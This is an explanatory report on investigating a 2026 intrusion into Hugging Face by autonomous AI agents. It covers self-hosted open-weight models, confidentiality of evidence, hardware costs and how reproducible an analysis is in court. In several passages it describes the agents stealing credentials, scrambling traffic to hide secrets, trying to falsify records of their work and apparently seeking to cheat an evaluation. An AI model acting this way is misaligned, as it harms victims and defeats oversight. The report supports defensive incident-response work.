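Nobody can switch off a downloaded model remotely, because running it doesn't involve its developer. Software on the defender's machine loads the weights from disk and runs the model locally, with no login or licence check over the internet unless someone has built one into that software. The developer can delete the public copy, close its own API or go out of business, and existing copies will keep working. A self-hosted model also keeps working if the defender disconnects the network from the internet to contain an intruder, which would cut off every hosted model.

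The day after the Fable shutdown, Z.AI launched GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face turned to in July. The company gave subscribers access first and scheduled the release of the weights for the following week. Its founder, Jie Tang, used the launch to call the sudden restriction of frontier models "deeply regrettable".

A downloaded copy helps only if the team has it before the attack. Many defenders would get theirs from Hugging Face, and an attack that took that site offline would have cut off the most obvious source just when people wanted a backup. An intruder might also delete the copy or take over the machine that runs it. A spare copy on a disconnected disk protects against deletion, and running the model on a machine separate from the company's ordinary network greatly reduces the risk of takeover.

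Governments can make an open-weight model unlawful to use even though they can't stop it from running. They could impose sanctions on its developer or adopt one of the proposed bans on open-weight models, and a company that follows legal advice would then have to stop using it. Either measure would probably come with more warning than Anthropic's customers had on 12 June.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Its training data doesn't cover flaws and attack methods that became public later, although a team can paste descriptions of them into the prompt. Stronger models also keep appearing. In June 2026, the best open-weight models were 16 points behind Fable 5 on a broad index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Towards AI. After two years, a neglected backup may still run but be unable to follow what a newer agent did, so defenders need to replace and retest it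 regularly.

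## Keeping evidence confidential, and the hardware that takes

A defender that runs a model on its own machines also controls who reads the evidence. Hugging Face called this a second benefit of using GLM-5.2, since "no attacker data, and none of the credentials it referenced, left our environment". That is true of the analysis with GLM-5.2, but the company had already sent attack logs to hosted models. A provider has to receive a request before blocking it, so some attacker data had left the environment. It's unclear whether those first requests contained live credentials.

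### What the evidence contains

The log of a break-in often contains copies of whatever the intruder touched, including working credentials. In July 2026 the agents at Hugging Face found a signing key that let them create valid identity tokens, according to noze. Anyone who read that key in a log could have done the same until Hugging Face replaced it. Investigators can't simply remove credentials first, because they may not yet know which ones the log contains.

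Logs also reveal unpatched flaws and the exact commands that exploit them. One stolen credential gave the agents control of several clusters because a shared account had too many privileges. An outsider who saw that part of the log before the repair would have known where to attack.

A company can't replace a customer's name, address or search history the way it can replace a password. Under European data protection law, a company that sends such data to a model provider normally needs a data-processing contract and, if the data leaves Europe, a legal basis for the transfer.

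Some of the evidence may belong to other organisations. According to a passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. That sandbox ran on another company's infrastructure. The five datasets the agents accessed held solutions to two security benchmarks, which would be much less useful if the solutions leaked. A victim may not have the right to share such material.

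The case file may also contain legal advice, such as a lawyer's view on whether the company was negligent. In the US, sharing privileged advice with an outsider can give an opponent grounds to argue that the company has given up the privilege. It's safest to keep such advice out of a hosted model's prompts until a lawyer has agreed to share it.

Even a short prompt about a single alert can include internal addresses, machine names, open ports and the indicators of compromise found so far, according to the cloud company Spheron. Anyone who reads it learns what the defenders know and can guess what they have missed. Spheron rents out machines for self-hosting, so it benefits from this argument, but its description of the data is accurate.

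### One log file's path through a hosted API

Suppose an analyst sends a hosted model 50 log entries, one of which contains a working cloud password. The analyst's software may save a transcript, and any outside service that monitors the company's AI traffic may keep another. Encryption protects the entries as they cross the internet, but the provider has to decrypt them for the model to process.

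The provider's classifiers then scan the text and record a verdict. The model answers, and the provider may keep the processed prompt for a short time to make follow-up questions cheaper. Under the standard terms Anthropic and OpenAI had published by early 2026, both could keep API prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Neither trained its models on them unless the customer agreed.

If a classifier flags the file, the provider may keep it for much longer. Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Authorised staff can read stored prompts when they investigate suspected abuse, and OpenAI may also use outside contractors. A forensic team is therefore more likely than most customers to have its data kept and read. But a blocked request doesn't necessarily count as a violation, and a vetted account should attract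 fewer flags.

A customer can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider normally deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has replied. Anthropic could still keep a session's contents for up to two years if it flagged the session for breaking its rules. OpenAI left customers' text out of its abuse-monitoring logs but could keep images it suspected of showing child abuse. OpenAI had to approve each customer in advance, and some features of its API didn't qualify. Providers change these terms often and may set stricter ones for their most capable models, so a team needs to check the terms for the exact model and account it would use.

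A court can also override the normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company to keep output data that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API customers, who had no part in the dispute, but not those with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September. A provider may also have to hand over stored prompts under a subpoena or warrant.

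### When the provider made the intruder

If the provider's own agent is the intruder, the victim is sending its prompts to a company under investigation, possibly before either side knows it. The provider would already have some of the information in them. In July, OpenAI's agents had already saved Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's responders later found. But the provider could also learn from the prompts which of its agents' actions the victim had detected or missed. A company facing a lawsuit could use that to decide how much to admit.

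Contracts usually let a provider examine customers' data for security purposes. A lab looking for an escaped agent could argue that this allows it to search customers' prompts for traces of the agent. The search might help the victim. If a customer's logs had contained the address of one of OpenAI's servers, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents days earlier. But the victim would not have chosen what to share or when. Hugging Face could decide what to reveal because it compared its findings with OpenAI's after the connection became clear.

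Deletion can also become harder, because once a lab expects a lawsuit, US law generally requires it to preserve relevant material, which could include the victim's prompts. An opposing lawyer might then obtain the victim's early guesses about the attack, including wrong ones.

Most of these risks also exist with a provider that had no part in the attack, but that provider has much less reason to look at the victim's evidence. If the victim later learns that its provider built the attacking agent, it can't take back the evidence it has already sent.

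### Alternatives to self-hosting

| Option | Who can still read the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before sending | The provider, except for what the defender removed | Hidden secrets get through |
| Zero-retention contract | The provider, while it handles the request | Flagged content and legal orders |
| Hosted model in the defender's cloud account | The cloud company, while it handles the request | The intruder may already be in the account |
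| Confidential computing | The software inside the sealed environment | Limited choice of models, and physical attacks |
| Self-hosting | The defender, and any intruder who reaches the machine | Cost and upkeep |

Redaction means removing sensitive details from a log before sending it. A good tool replaces each password with a consistent label, such as "credential 7", so the model can still connect the password's theft with its later use. The defender keeps the real values. This works well for secrets in a recognisable form, but the agents at Hugging Face had split up, scrambled and compressed much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, and investigators recovered the rest after working out the scrambling key. A redaction tool that relied on the same scan would have missed three quarters of the secrets. Someone glancing at the log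 couldn't read them, but a capable model might decode them, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

A team may therefore need a self-hosted model to redact its logs before sending them to a hosted one. Redaction also doesn't prevent refusals, because the attack commands have to stay in the text.

A zero-retention contract is cheap and needs no new hardware. It mainly protects against later exposure through a subpoena or a break-in at the provider. It doesn't stop the provider from reading a request as it arrives.

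Using a hosted model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock can keep the evidence away from the model's maker, which is valuable if the maker's agent is the intruder. The defender still has to trust the cloud company and check whether it shares flagged prompts with the maker. The defender should also use a separate account, because an intruder who has stolen the defender's cloud credentials, as the agents did at Hugging Face, might be able to read the investigation as it happens.

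Confidential computing uses processor features to encrypt data in memory while a program uses it. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. This is meant to keep out even the company that owns the machine. It suits open-weight models best, because the customer can choose the model and inspect the software around it, whereas the maker of a closed model would have to agree to run it this way. In October 2025, however, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such systems using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the main danger is from someone inside the data centre.

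Self-hosting avoids sending evidence outside, but the defender then has to protect it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined a compromised machine to the company's private network and reached 181 devices on it. A forensic server on that network might have been one of them. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, tells firms that host their own AI tools to control access strictly and divide up their networks. Milner and Weinberger add in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that the software around the model needs vetting before an emergency.

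The strongest protection is to disconnect the forensic machine from the internet and from the company's ordinary network. The security software company Tracecat (2026) advises customers to set up internal replacements for services such as storage and logins, and to test that everything loads, before cutting the connection. Disconnecting is probably the best option for highly sensitive evidence if the defender can afford suitable hardware.

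### How much memory GLM-5.2 needs

In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) urges every enterprise security team to prepare a self-hosted model now. For a model as large as GLM-5.2, the main obstacle is memory. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters (published counts range from 743 to 753 billion). It uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory for the model to run at full speed.

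Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the calculation is:

744 billion × 0.5 bytes = 372 GB

The real files are larger, partly because NVFP4, the 4-bit format Hugging Face used, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for each block of 16 parameters. This adds half a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 419 GB. The most sensitive parts of the model also stay at higher precision, so the version Hugging Face ran takes up about 465 GB, according to *GLM-5.2*, a set-up guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

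Quantisation seems to reduce quality only slightly. NVIDIA (2026) compared the 4-bit version with the 8-bit one on five benchmarks, and the scores differed by less than one point on each. The 4-bit version scored slightly higher on three, so the differences may be mostly noise. But none of the benchmarks tests forensic work, and NVIDIA made the quantised version itself.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The cloud company Vultr measured this on GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size, with eight B200 cards. After loading the 8-bit weights, each card had 64.5 GiB free, enough for 691,392 tokens in total. That is about 0.1 MB per token on each card.

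If each log entry took 300 tokens (an invented figure), a batch of 50 would need about 1.5 GB of working memory on each card. The entire log of 17,600 actions would be about 5.3 million tokens, far more than GLM-5.2's limit of about one million, so the team would have to split it anyway. A defender that works in batches therefore doesn't need the extra memory that very long inputs require.

### What the machines cost

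The standard choice is a server with eight data-centre GPUs, the processors that run large models. Eight H200 cards have 1,128 GB of memory in total and can run the 8-bit version. Eight B200 cards have 1,440 GB and can also handle million-token inputs. Such servers typically cost several hundred thousand dollars, but they can also be rented. In June 2026, Spheron advertised eight H200 cards from $38.16 an hour, which comes to about $6,400 a week or $334,000 a year.

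Eight workstation cards are a cheaper option. Lorbus, in *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, tested a 459 GB version on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards with 96 GB each. That version needs at least six cards to load, and Lorbus recommends eight to leave room for working memory. The typical rental price of one card was $1.46 an hour on 14 November 2026, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Eight would cost about $12 an hour, or just under $2,000 a week, if a renter could find all eight in one machine.

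The type of card matters as well as its memory. NVIDIA supports its 4-bit version of the model only on its newer Blackwell cards. A defender with older Hopper cards, such as the H200, can use a different build, *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, which runs only on Hopper. Buying a server before choosing a version of the model could be an expensive mistake.

A reader who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure suggested a much smaller set-up of four DGX Sparks, which are NVIDIA desktop computers with up to 128 GB of memory each. Together they have 512 GB. Loading the 465 GB version would leave about 12 GB per machine for the operating system and working memory, which is tight but could be enough for modest batches. NVIDIA's list of supported hardware for GLM-5.2 doesn't include the Spark, so a team would have to test this set-up carefully.

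A memory shortage has raised the price of such machines. In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced a cheaper Spark with only 64 GB of memory for $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). The 128 GB version costs more, so four would cost over $20,000 before networking equipment.

| Machine | Total memory | Can it hold the 465 GB version? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
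| Eight B200 cards | 1,440 GB | Yes, with room for very long inputs | Several hundred thousand dollars to buy |
| Eight H200 cards | 1,128 GB | Enough memory, but needs a different version | From $38 an hour to rent |
| Eight RTX PRO 6000 cards | 768 GB | Yes | About $12 an hour to rent |
| Four 128 GB DGX Sparks | 512 GB | Barely | Over $20,000 to buy |
| One 64 GB DGX Spark | 64 GB | No | $4,999 to buy |

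The Sparks would also be slow. For each token GLM-5.2 generates, they would have to read its 40 billion active parameters from memory, which is at least 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A Spark can read 273 GB a second, so four of them could produce at most about 55 tokens a second (4 × 273 ÷ 20) if they shared the work perfectly. In practice they would lose time passing data to one another.

If they managed 15 tokens a second and the model wrote 2,000 tokens for each of 352 batches of log entries, the job would take about 13 hours. vLLM's guide gives a speed of over 70 tokens a second for a single request on eight H20 cards, also data-centre GPUs, which would cut the time to under three hours. A large server can also work on many requests at once. A small company might accept an overnight run for the full reconstruction, but it would want faster answers while an intruder was still active.

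### What a small organisation can run

Many small organisations would do better to start with a smaller model. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes how the software consultancy Caktus runs two on one workstation, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 96 GB card and a 35-billion-parameter one on a 32 GB card. Both can read about 262,000 tokens at a time. The larger model activates only 3 billion parameters per token and writes more than twice as fast, so staff use it for everyday work and save the smaller one for planning and difficult reasoning.

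Caktus uses the models mainly for programming, but its reasons for running them itself would also apply to a defender. It wants to keep clients' code and data under its own control, and some clients forbid outside AI services. The models can be reached only through a private network. Agents with unrestricted permissions run in isolated virtual machines, away from client data. McNulty and Copeland warn that setting up and maintaining the system takes time and won't suit everyone.

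Either Qwen model would also fit on the $4,999 Spark, since the 27-billion-parameter one takes up about 27 GB at 8 bits. A model of this size might not be able to reconstruct an attack as complex as July's. But it could help find secrets in a log and replace them with labels, so the team could send the rest to a stronger hosted model. It could also handle the most sensitive documents, which are often short. A company with no technical staff would probably get more from a contract with a forensic firm that already has suitable hardware.

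### Shared and emergency capacity

Renting a large server only during an attack would save most of the cost, but one may not be available. In early 2026, customers looking for GPUs faced "high prices, and almost no availability", according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The price lists from June and November show that offers existed by then, but a victim might still be unable to get eight matching cards on a particular night. Buying a server later may also cost more. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has told its largest customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases from early 2027.

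A defender who plans to rent should reserve the capacity and keep a copy of the weights ready. Downloading 465 GB takes about an hour at one gigabit a second, but more than ten hours at 100 megabits a second. The choice of rental company also affects confidentiality, because the evidence will be on its machines. Some of the cheapest offers come from marketplaces where the machine's owner may be a stranger. For unredacted logs, a dedicated server from a company with a signed data-processing agreement is a better choice, preferably with confidential computing.

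Sharing a server within an industry, as David Bianco of Cisco Talos proposed, would also spread the cost. If 20 companies split the $334,000 annual rent, each would pay about $17,000. If each needed the server for five days a year at random times, a company that was attacked would have about a 26% chance of finding it already in use (19 × 5 ÷ 365). Several companies could use the server at once, but they would have to trust the operator to keep their evidence separate.

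Members would be more likely to need the shared server at the same time if one group of agents attacked several of them in the same week, so they would have to agree in advance who goes first. The server would also be an attractive target, since it would hold evidence about many companies' weaknesses. The operator could reduce that risk by giving each member separate encrypted storage, erasing the evidence after every case and keeping the server disconnected between emergencies.

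## Checking and repeating an AI-assisted investigation

A company that keeps its evidence on its own machines still has to convince outsiders that it interpreted the evidence correctly. An auditor may ask how the company knows which customer records the intruder opened. An insurer will want the date and cause of the break-in, which can decide whether the policy covers it. A regulator may check that the company notified everyone affected, and the other side's expert in a lawsuit will look for mistakes. If a model analyzed much of the evidence, any of them could fairly ask how the company would know if the model had made a mistake.

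### What outsiders need

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. *Digital forensics, from evidence handling to admissibility*, by the security company Vectra AI, explains that documentation and chain of custody run through all four phases. It also notes that NIST warns readers not to treat the guide as legal advice or as instructions for a criminal investigation.

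ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard on handling digital evidence, distinguishes repeatable processes from reproducible ones. A process is repeatable if the same method and tools give the same result under the same conditions, and reproducible if different tools or conditions also give that result. An examiner could repeat a model's analysis by running the model again, or reproduce it by reading the log without a model.

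| Need | Hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered evidence | Depends on how the defender stores the originals | The same |
| Chain of custody | The provider also handles a copy | Copies can stay with the defender |
| Known tool version | The provider's version name | A fingerprint of every model file |
| Repeatable method | Only while the provider offers that version | As long as someone has the files and suitable hardware |
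| Known error rate | Test results may go out of date when the provider changes something | Test results stay valid for the same files, software and settings |

To show that evidence is unaltered, an investigator computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each log file before the analysis starts. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Anyone who later receives the log can recompute its hash and compare it with the first. Sending a copy of the log to a hosted model doesn't alter the original.

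A fingerprint can't show that a log was accurate when the investigator collected it. In July, the sandbox logs came from another company's infrastructure, so part of the chain of custody began outside Hugging Face. Some of the agents had also tried to falsify records of their own work. An opponent could ask who could have changed the sandbox logs before Hugging Face copied them, and the answer doesn't depend on which model the investigators used.

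### What courts may ask about a model's output

The US has no federal evidence rule specifically for AI output. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says Rule 702 already requires expert witnesses to show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. He sees a gap when a witness who isn't an expert testifies about an AI system's output. Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying Rule 702's tests to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

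The proposal has stalled. The public commented on a first draft between August 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Most commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to the drafting committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee revised the text in May 2026 but didn't put it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

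The revised draft is still a good guide to what a sceptical judge might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In the accompanying note, which Furman reproduces, the committee suggests that judges consider:

- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances like those of the case
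- whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this with evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

Open weights help most by making the model accessible. The opponent's expert can download it and test the finding without asking the victim or the developer. An expert testing a hosted model's finding has to use whatever version is available by then, and its safeguards may block the attack log as they blocked Hugging Face's.

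A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody, and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the evidence. The last of these would apply to a victim that analysed its logs with a language model. The challenger would still need enough evidence for a finding of fabrication, but the victim would be wise to keep the original logs separate from anything a model has cleaned up, translated or summarised.

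In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that experts disclose when AI produced or informed a significant part of a report. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the disclosure might cover the method and, exceptionally, the tool. In a 2026 family case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help write a parenting assessment, and the judge felt unable to give the report considerable weight. Although the case didn't involve computer forensics, it shows that careless use of AI can damage an expert's evidence even when the court admits it.

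### Knowing which model did the work

Customers of a hosted model know its name and sometimes a dated version, but these don't specify everything that affects its answers. Fable 5 changed considerably under the same name in less than a month, between its launch with hidden limits and the introduction of a stricter classifier on 1 July. If a case file gives only "Fable 5, summer 2026", a later examiner can't be sure which system produced the analysis, and unrecorded fallbacks add to that uncertainty.

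Providers also retire old models, and a lawsuit over a break-in can easily continue after the hosted model used to analyse it has been withdrawn. Campbell and colleagues' study of refusals used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since removed from its API, so that part of the experiment can no longer be repeated there. Anyone can still download Llama-3.3-70B, the study's open-weight model.

A defender can fingerprint an open-weight model's files just as they would a log. If two examiners' files have the same fingerprints, they have the same weights, even if they work years apart. The name GLM-5.2 isn't enough to establish this, because NVIDIA's 4-bit build for Blackwell cards and the build for Hopper cards contain different numbers and could give different answers. The record should also include the files that control how software splits text into tokens and formats the prompt, since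 changing them can also alter the output.

Hugging Face named GLM-5.2 in its disclosure but didn't give the build, software version, settings or prompts. An expert's report would have to include these details, though a public notice hardly needs them.

### Why the same model can give different answers

A language model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same prompt. It generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the same prompt can produce different text even when the user fixes the settings and the seed.

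The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The processors that run language models keep more digits in many calculations, but they do an enormous number of additions for every token.

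The order depends partly on what else the server is doing. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the sums. In models like GLM-5.2, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the other requests in a batch can also affect which parameters a token uses, according to *DiFR* (2025).

The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. If a model gives "read" a probability of 41.2% and "copied" 41.1%, a rounding difference could put "copied" first, and that word would influence everything the model writes afterwards. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the effects of such variation are "not purely cosmetic". In a data breach report, whether the attacker read or copied a file could determine whom the company has to notify.

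Batch-invariant inference uses calculation routines that give a request the same result however many others run beside it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, introduced the approach and that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both use it. A second examiner with the same model, software and hardware can then run a request once and check for an exact match.

The method slows the server. *LLM-42* describes a server that was handling ten ordinary requests when it received another that required identical results. Throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. In *CoRun*'s tests of individual operations, batch-invariant matrix multiplication took 36.2 times as long as the standard version in the worst case. *CoRun* proposes a faster method that relies on keeping batches the same shape.

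These drawbacks matter most to a company serving many customers at once. A defender with its own server can send requests one at a time, which keeps the batch size constant and should remove most of this variation. The earlier estimate of under three hours on eight H20 cards already assumed single requests. Customers of a hosted model usually can't keep the batch size constant, because they don't control what else the provider's servers process. Even with a self-hosted model, an exact match may require the same type of processor.

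Most outsiders need a second run to support the same findings, but they don't need it to match the first word for word, just as they wouldn't expect two human examiners to write identical reports. Even the findings may differ between runs. Suppose an investigation produced 20 findings and each had a 95% chance of appearing in any one run, independently of the others (both figures are invented). The chance that a rerun would contain all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The committee's note on Rule 707 mentions prior inconsistencies as a way to attack AI output, so an opponent could use even one missing finding to challenge the analysis. A team would do better to run the analysis several times itself and disclose which findings appeared in each run.

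Hugging Face used analysis agents. An agent's run is harder to repeat than a single request, because one different word early on can lead the agent to search another part of the log. The team therefore needs to record every command an agent ran and every result it received, as well as its final report.

### A record for one finding

The table shows what a team might keep for a single finding. All the details are invented, and the fingerprints are shortened.

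| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Full attack log, fingerprint 7c1e…90ab, stored as read-only |
| Input | Lines 8,401 to 8,450 of the log, fingerprint 2d84…f3c7 |
| Model | GLM-5.2, NVIDIA 4-bit build; list of all file fingerprints attached |
| Software and hardware | vLLM, packaged in a file with fingerprint 51be…07d4; eight RTX PRO 6000 cards |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 1, one request at a time |
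| Prompt | Asks for every credential the intruder accessed, with the log line for each; full text attached |
| Output | "The intruder stole and used a cluster token (line 8,417)." |
| Log line 8,417 | `2026-07-11T14:07:32Z worker-17 cat /secrets/token exit=0` |
| Person's check | The line shows that the intruder read the token, but not that it used it. Finding changed to "read a cluster token". Signed and dated by the examiner. |

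The model's answer went beyond the evidence. The command `cat` displays a file, and `exit=0` means that the command succeeded. The examiner would need an entry from the cluster's own logs to establish that the intruder also used the token. Anyone who doubts the corrected finding can check line 8,417 without running a model. Once someone finds the mistake, the team can use the other entries to look for the same mistake in other findings from the same prompt.

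The record for a hosted model would contain the provider's version name, the time and identifier of each request, and any notice that a fallback model had answered. The provider's own copy of the prompt and answer, if it still has one, could help prove that the victim didn't edit the answer afterwards. A self-hosting victim lacks this outside confirmation, but can get something similar by sending its lawyers or a time-stamping service a fingerprint of each day's records, which doesn't reveal their contents.

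### Reasoning traces and explanations

Providers often give customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning, while a defender running an open-weight model can usually save the full text. A reviewer can use that text to find where the model misread a log entry or confused two machines.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, did so about 39% of the time. Both models are old, and the test questions were nothing like attack logs. Even so, an auditor should treat a reasoning trace as a source of leads, not as proof of why the model reached a conclusion.

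An expert with the weights could inspect all 744 billion of GLM-5.2's parameters without learning why the model connected two events. Open weights also don't reveal the training data, which can matter when someone repeats an investigation. If a model was trained after July 2026, its training data may include Hugging Face's published timeline, so its agreement with that timeline would be weak confirmation. GLM-5.2 came out in June, before the attack, so its training data can't include the timeline. A saved copy of an older model therefore has some value as a check even after better models appear.

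### How far checking against the log goes

A person can check a model's claims against the raw log whether or not the model is hosted. For a claim that something happened, such as the theft of a particular password, this is the most important check and often the only one an auditor or insurer needs. If the log entry is genuine and shows the event, it hardly matters which model found it or whether that model would find it again on a second run.

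Checking everything this way would take too long after a large attack. Hugging Face sorted its roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 groups, according to a passage from its timeline on skybrian-links, a page of saved links. At three minutes a group, checking them all would take one person 314 hours, or about eight working weeks. It makes sense to check every finding about customer data, stolen credentials and the original flaw, and only a random sample of the rest. The outside reviewers of OpenAI's records used random samples in a similar way.

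Investigators need to present conclusions about motive as inferences, because no single log entry can confirm them. Hugging Face did this in the summary that Schneier quotes. It introduced its account of why the agents chose their target with "as far as we were able to infer", and said it believed the agents wanted to cheat the evaluation.

Claims that something did not happen are even harder to check. Dubach points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that nothing left the environment. The logs may be incomplete, or the model may have missed an important entry. A person can test for the second problem by reading a random sample of the entries the model dismissed. If a sample of 300 contains nothing important, the team can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the dismissed entries are important. But in a log of 17,600 actions, 1% could be as many as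 176 entries, and any one of them could record the theft of a customer database.

A second model from another developer or an ordinary text search for known addresses and file names may catch some of these omissions. A self-hosted model has a clear advantage in a dispute over what the analysis missed, because the opponent's expert can run the whole log through the same model and see what it leaves out.

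## How well open-weight models do forensic work

A model's findings take much less effort to check if most of them are right. Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 is probably the best-documented use of an open-weight model on a real break-in. Several research groups have also tested open-weight and hosted models by giving both the same investigations.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Most of the log that Hugging Face analysed came from the code sandbox on Modal that the agents had worked from. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs there while stopping the attack, according to the passage that Schneier quotes. Almost everything in those logs was the intruder's work. But most victims have only their own logs, where a handful of hostile events may be hidden among millions of ordinary ones.

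The team matched the log entries to commands and to the code the agents had submitted to the sandbox, then to records from its own dataset workers and API. It sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, with an average of just under three actions each. The team still had a lot to read, and most of the actions had accomplished nothing.

The agents had scrambled much of their traffic with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The letter A, for example, is 01000001 in binary. Scrambled with the key 00101010, it becomes 01101011, which is the letter k, and applying the same key again turns k back into A. Anyone with the key can therefore unscramble that traffic, and the agents had left theirs in the logs. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, credits GLM-5.2 with helping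 to work out the scheme and recover the key, which revealed secrets that a simple scan had missed.

Decoding suits a language model because a wrong key produces gibberish instead of readable commands and passwords, so mistakes are easy to spot. But the scan's 25% success rate is its share of the secrets the team found with the key, so it leaves out any that both searches missed. Hugging Face says it deciphered "most" of the payloads, so some remained unread.

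GLM-5.2 also helped build an interface for browsing the actions and payloads. This may have been as useful as the model's own conclusions, because it let people read the evidence directly. Hosted models can do this too. In a separate case, investigators recovered more than 1,000 Claude and Codex sessions from a machine an attacker had used, and had Claude write a tool to go through them, according to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. Writing such a tool doesn't require sending the model every payload, which may make refusals less likely.

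Some of Hugging Face's most important conclusions rested on ordinary checks. noze reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and that Hugging Face's published software packages matched their expected fingerprints. Anyone with the same records could repeat both checks without a language model.

Hugging Face's claim to have saved days is an estimate, because nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, but it is believable for a log of this size. The "hours" the company reports seem to cover only the first reconstruction, since it made the claim on 16 July and published its full timeline eleven days later.

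AI did less well at raising the alarm. According to ZenML, an AI-based security agent pieced together the attack from signals in Hugging Face's monitoring tools, but the system rated the threat too low to call in the staff on duty. It's unclear whether a language model or a fixed rule assigned that rating.

### Comparing the findings with OpenAI's records

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, so its technical report offers a rare chance to check a victim's forensic work. But the two companies had shared information before Hugging Face published its timeline, so agreement between the timeline and the report is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, is a better test because it came out before either company knew of the connection.

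| Hugging Face's statement on 16 July | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack | Correct |
| The intruder got in through two flaws that let it run code | Partly correct: one of the two routes only read files |
| The intruder took cloud and cluster credentials and spread to several clusters over a weekend | Correct |
| The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials | Correct, but it also downloaded four private code repositories |
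| The model was a tricked hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one | Wrong |

The mistake about the entry route matters for repairs. The first route was a malicious dataset file that made a worker expose files from its own disk, including passwords. OpenAI confirms this step ran no commands, so a team that looked only for places where outsiders could run code might have left the route open. Hugging Face did close it, and there's no way to tell whether the wrong description came from GLM-5.2, a person, or haste in writing the public notice. Hugging Face may also have left out the missing repositories on purpose, since a first notice needn't list everything.

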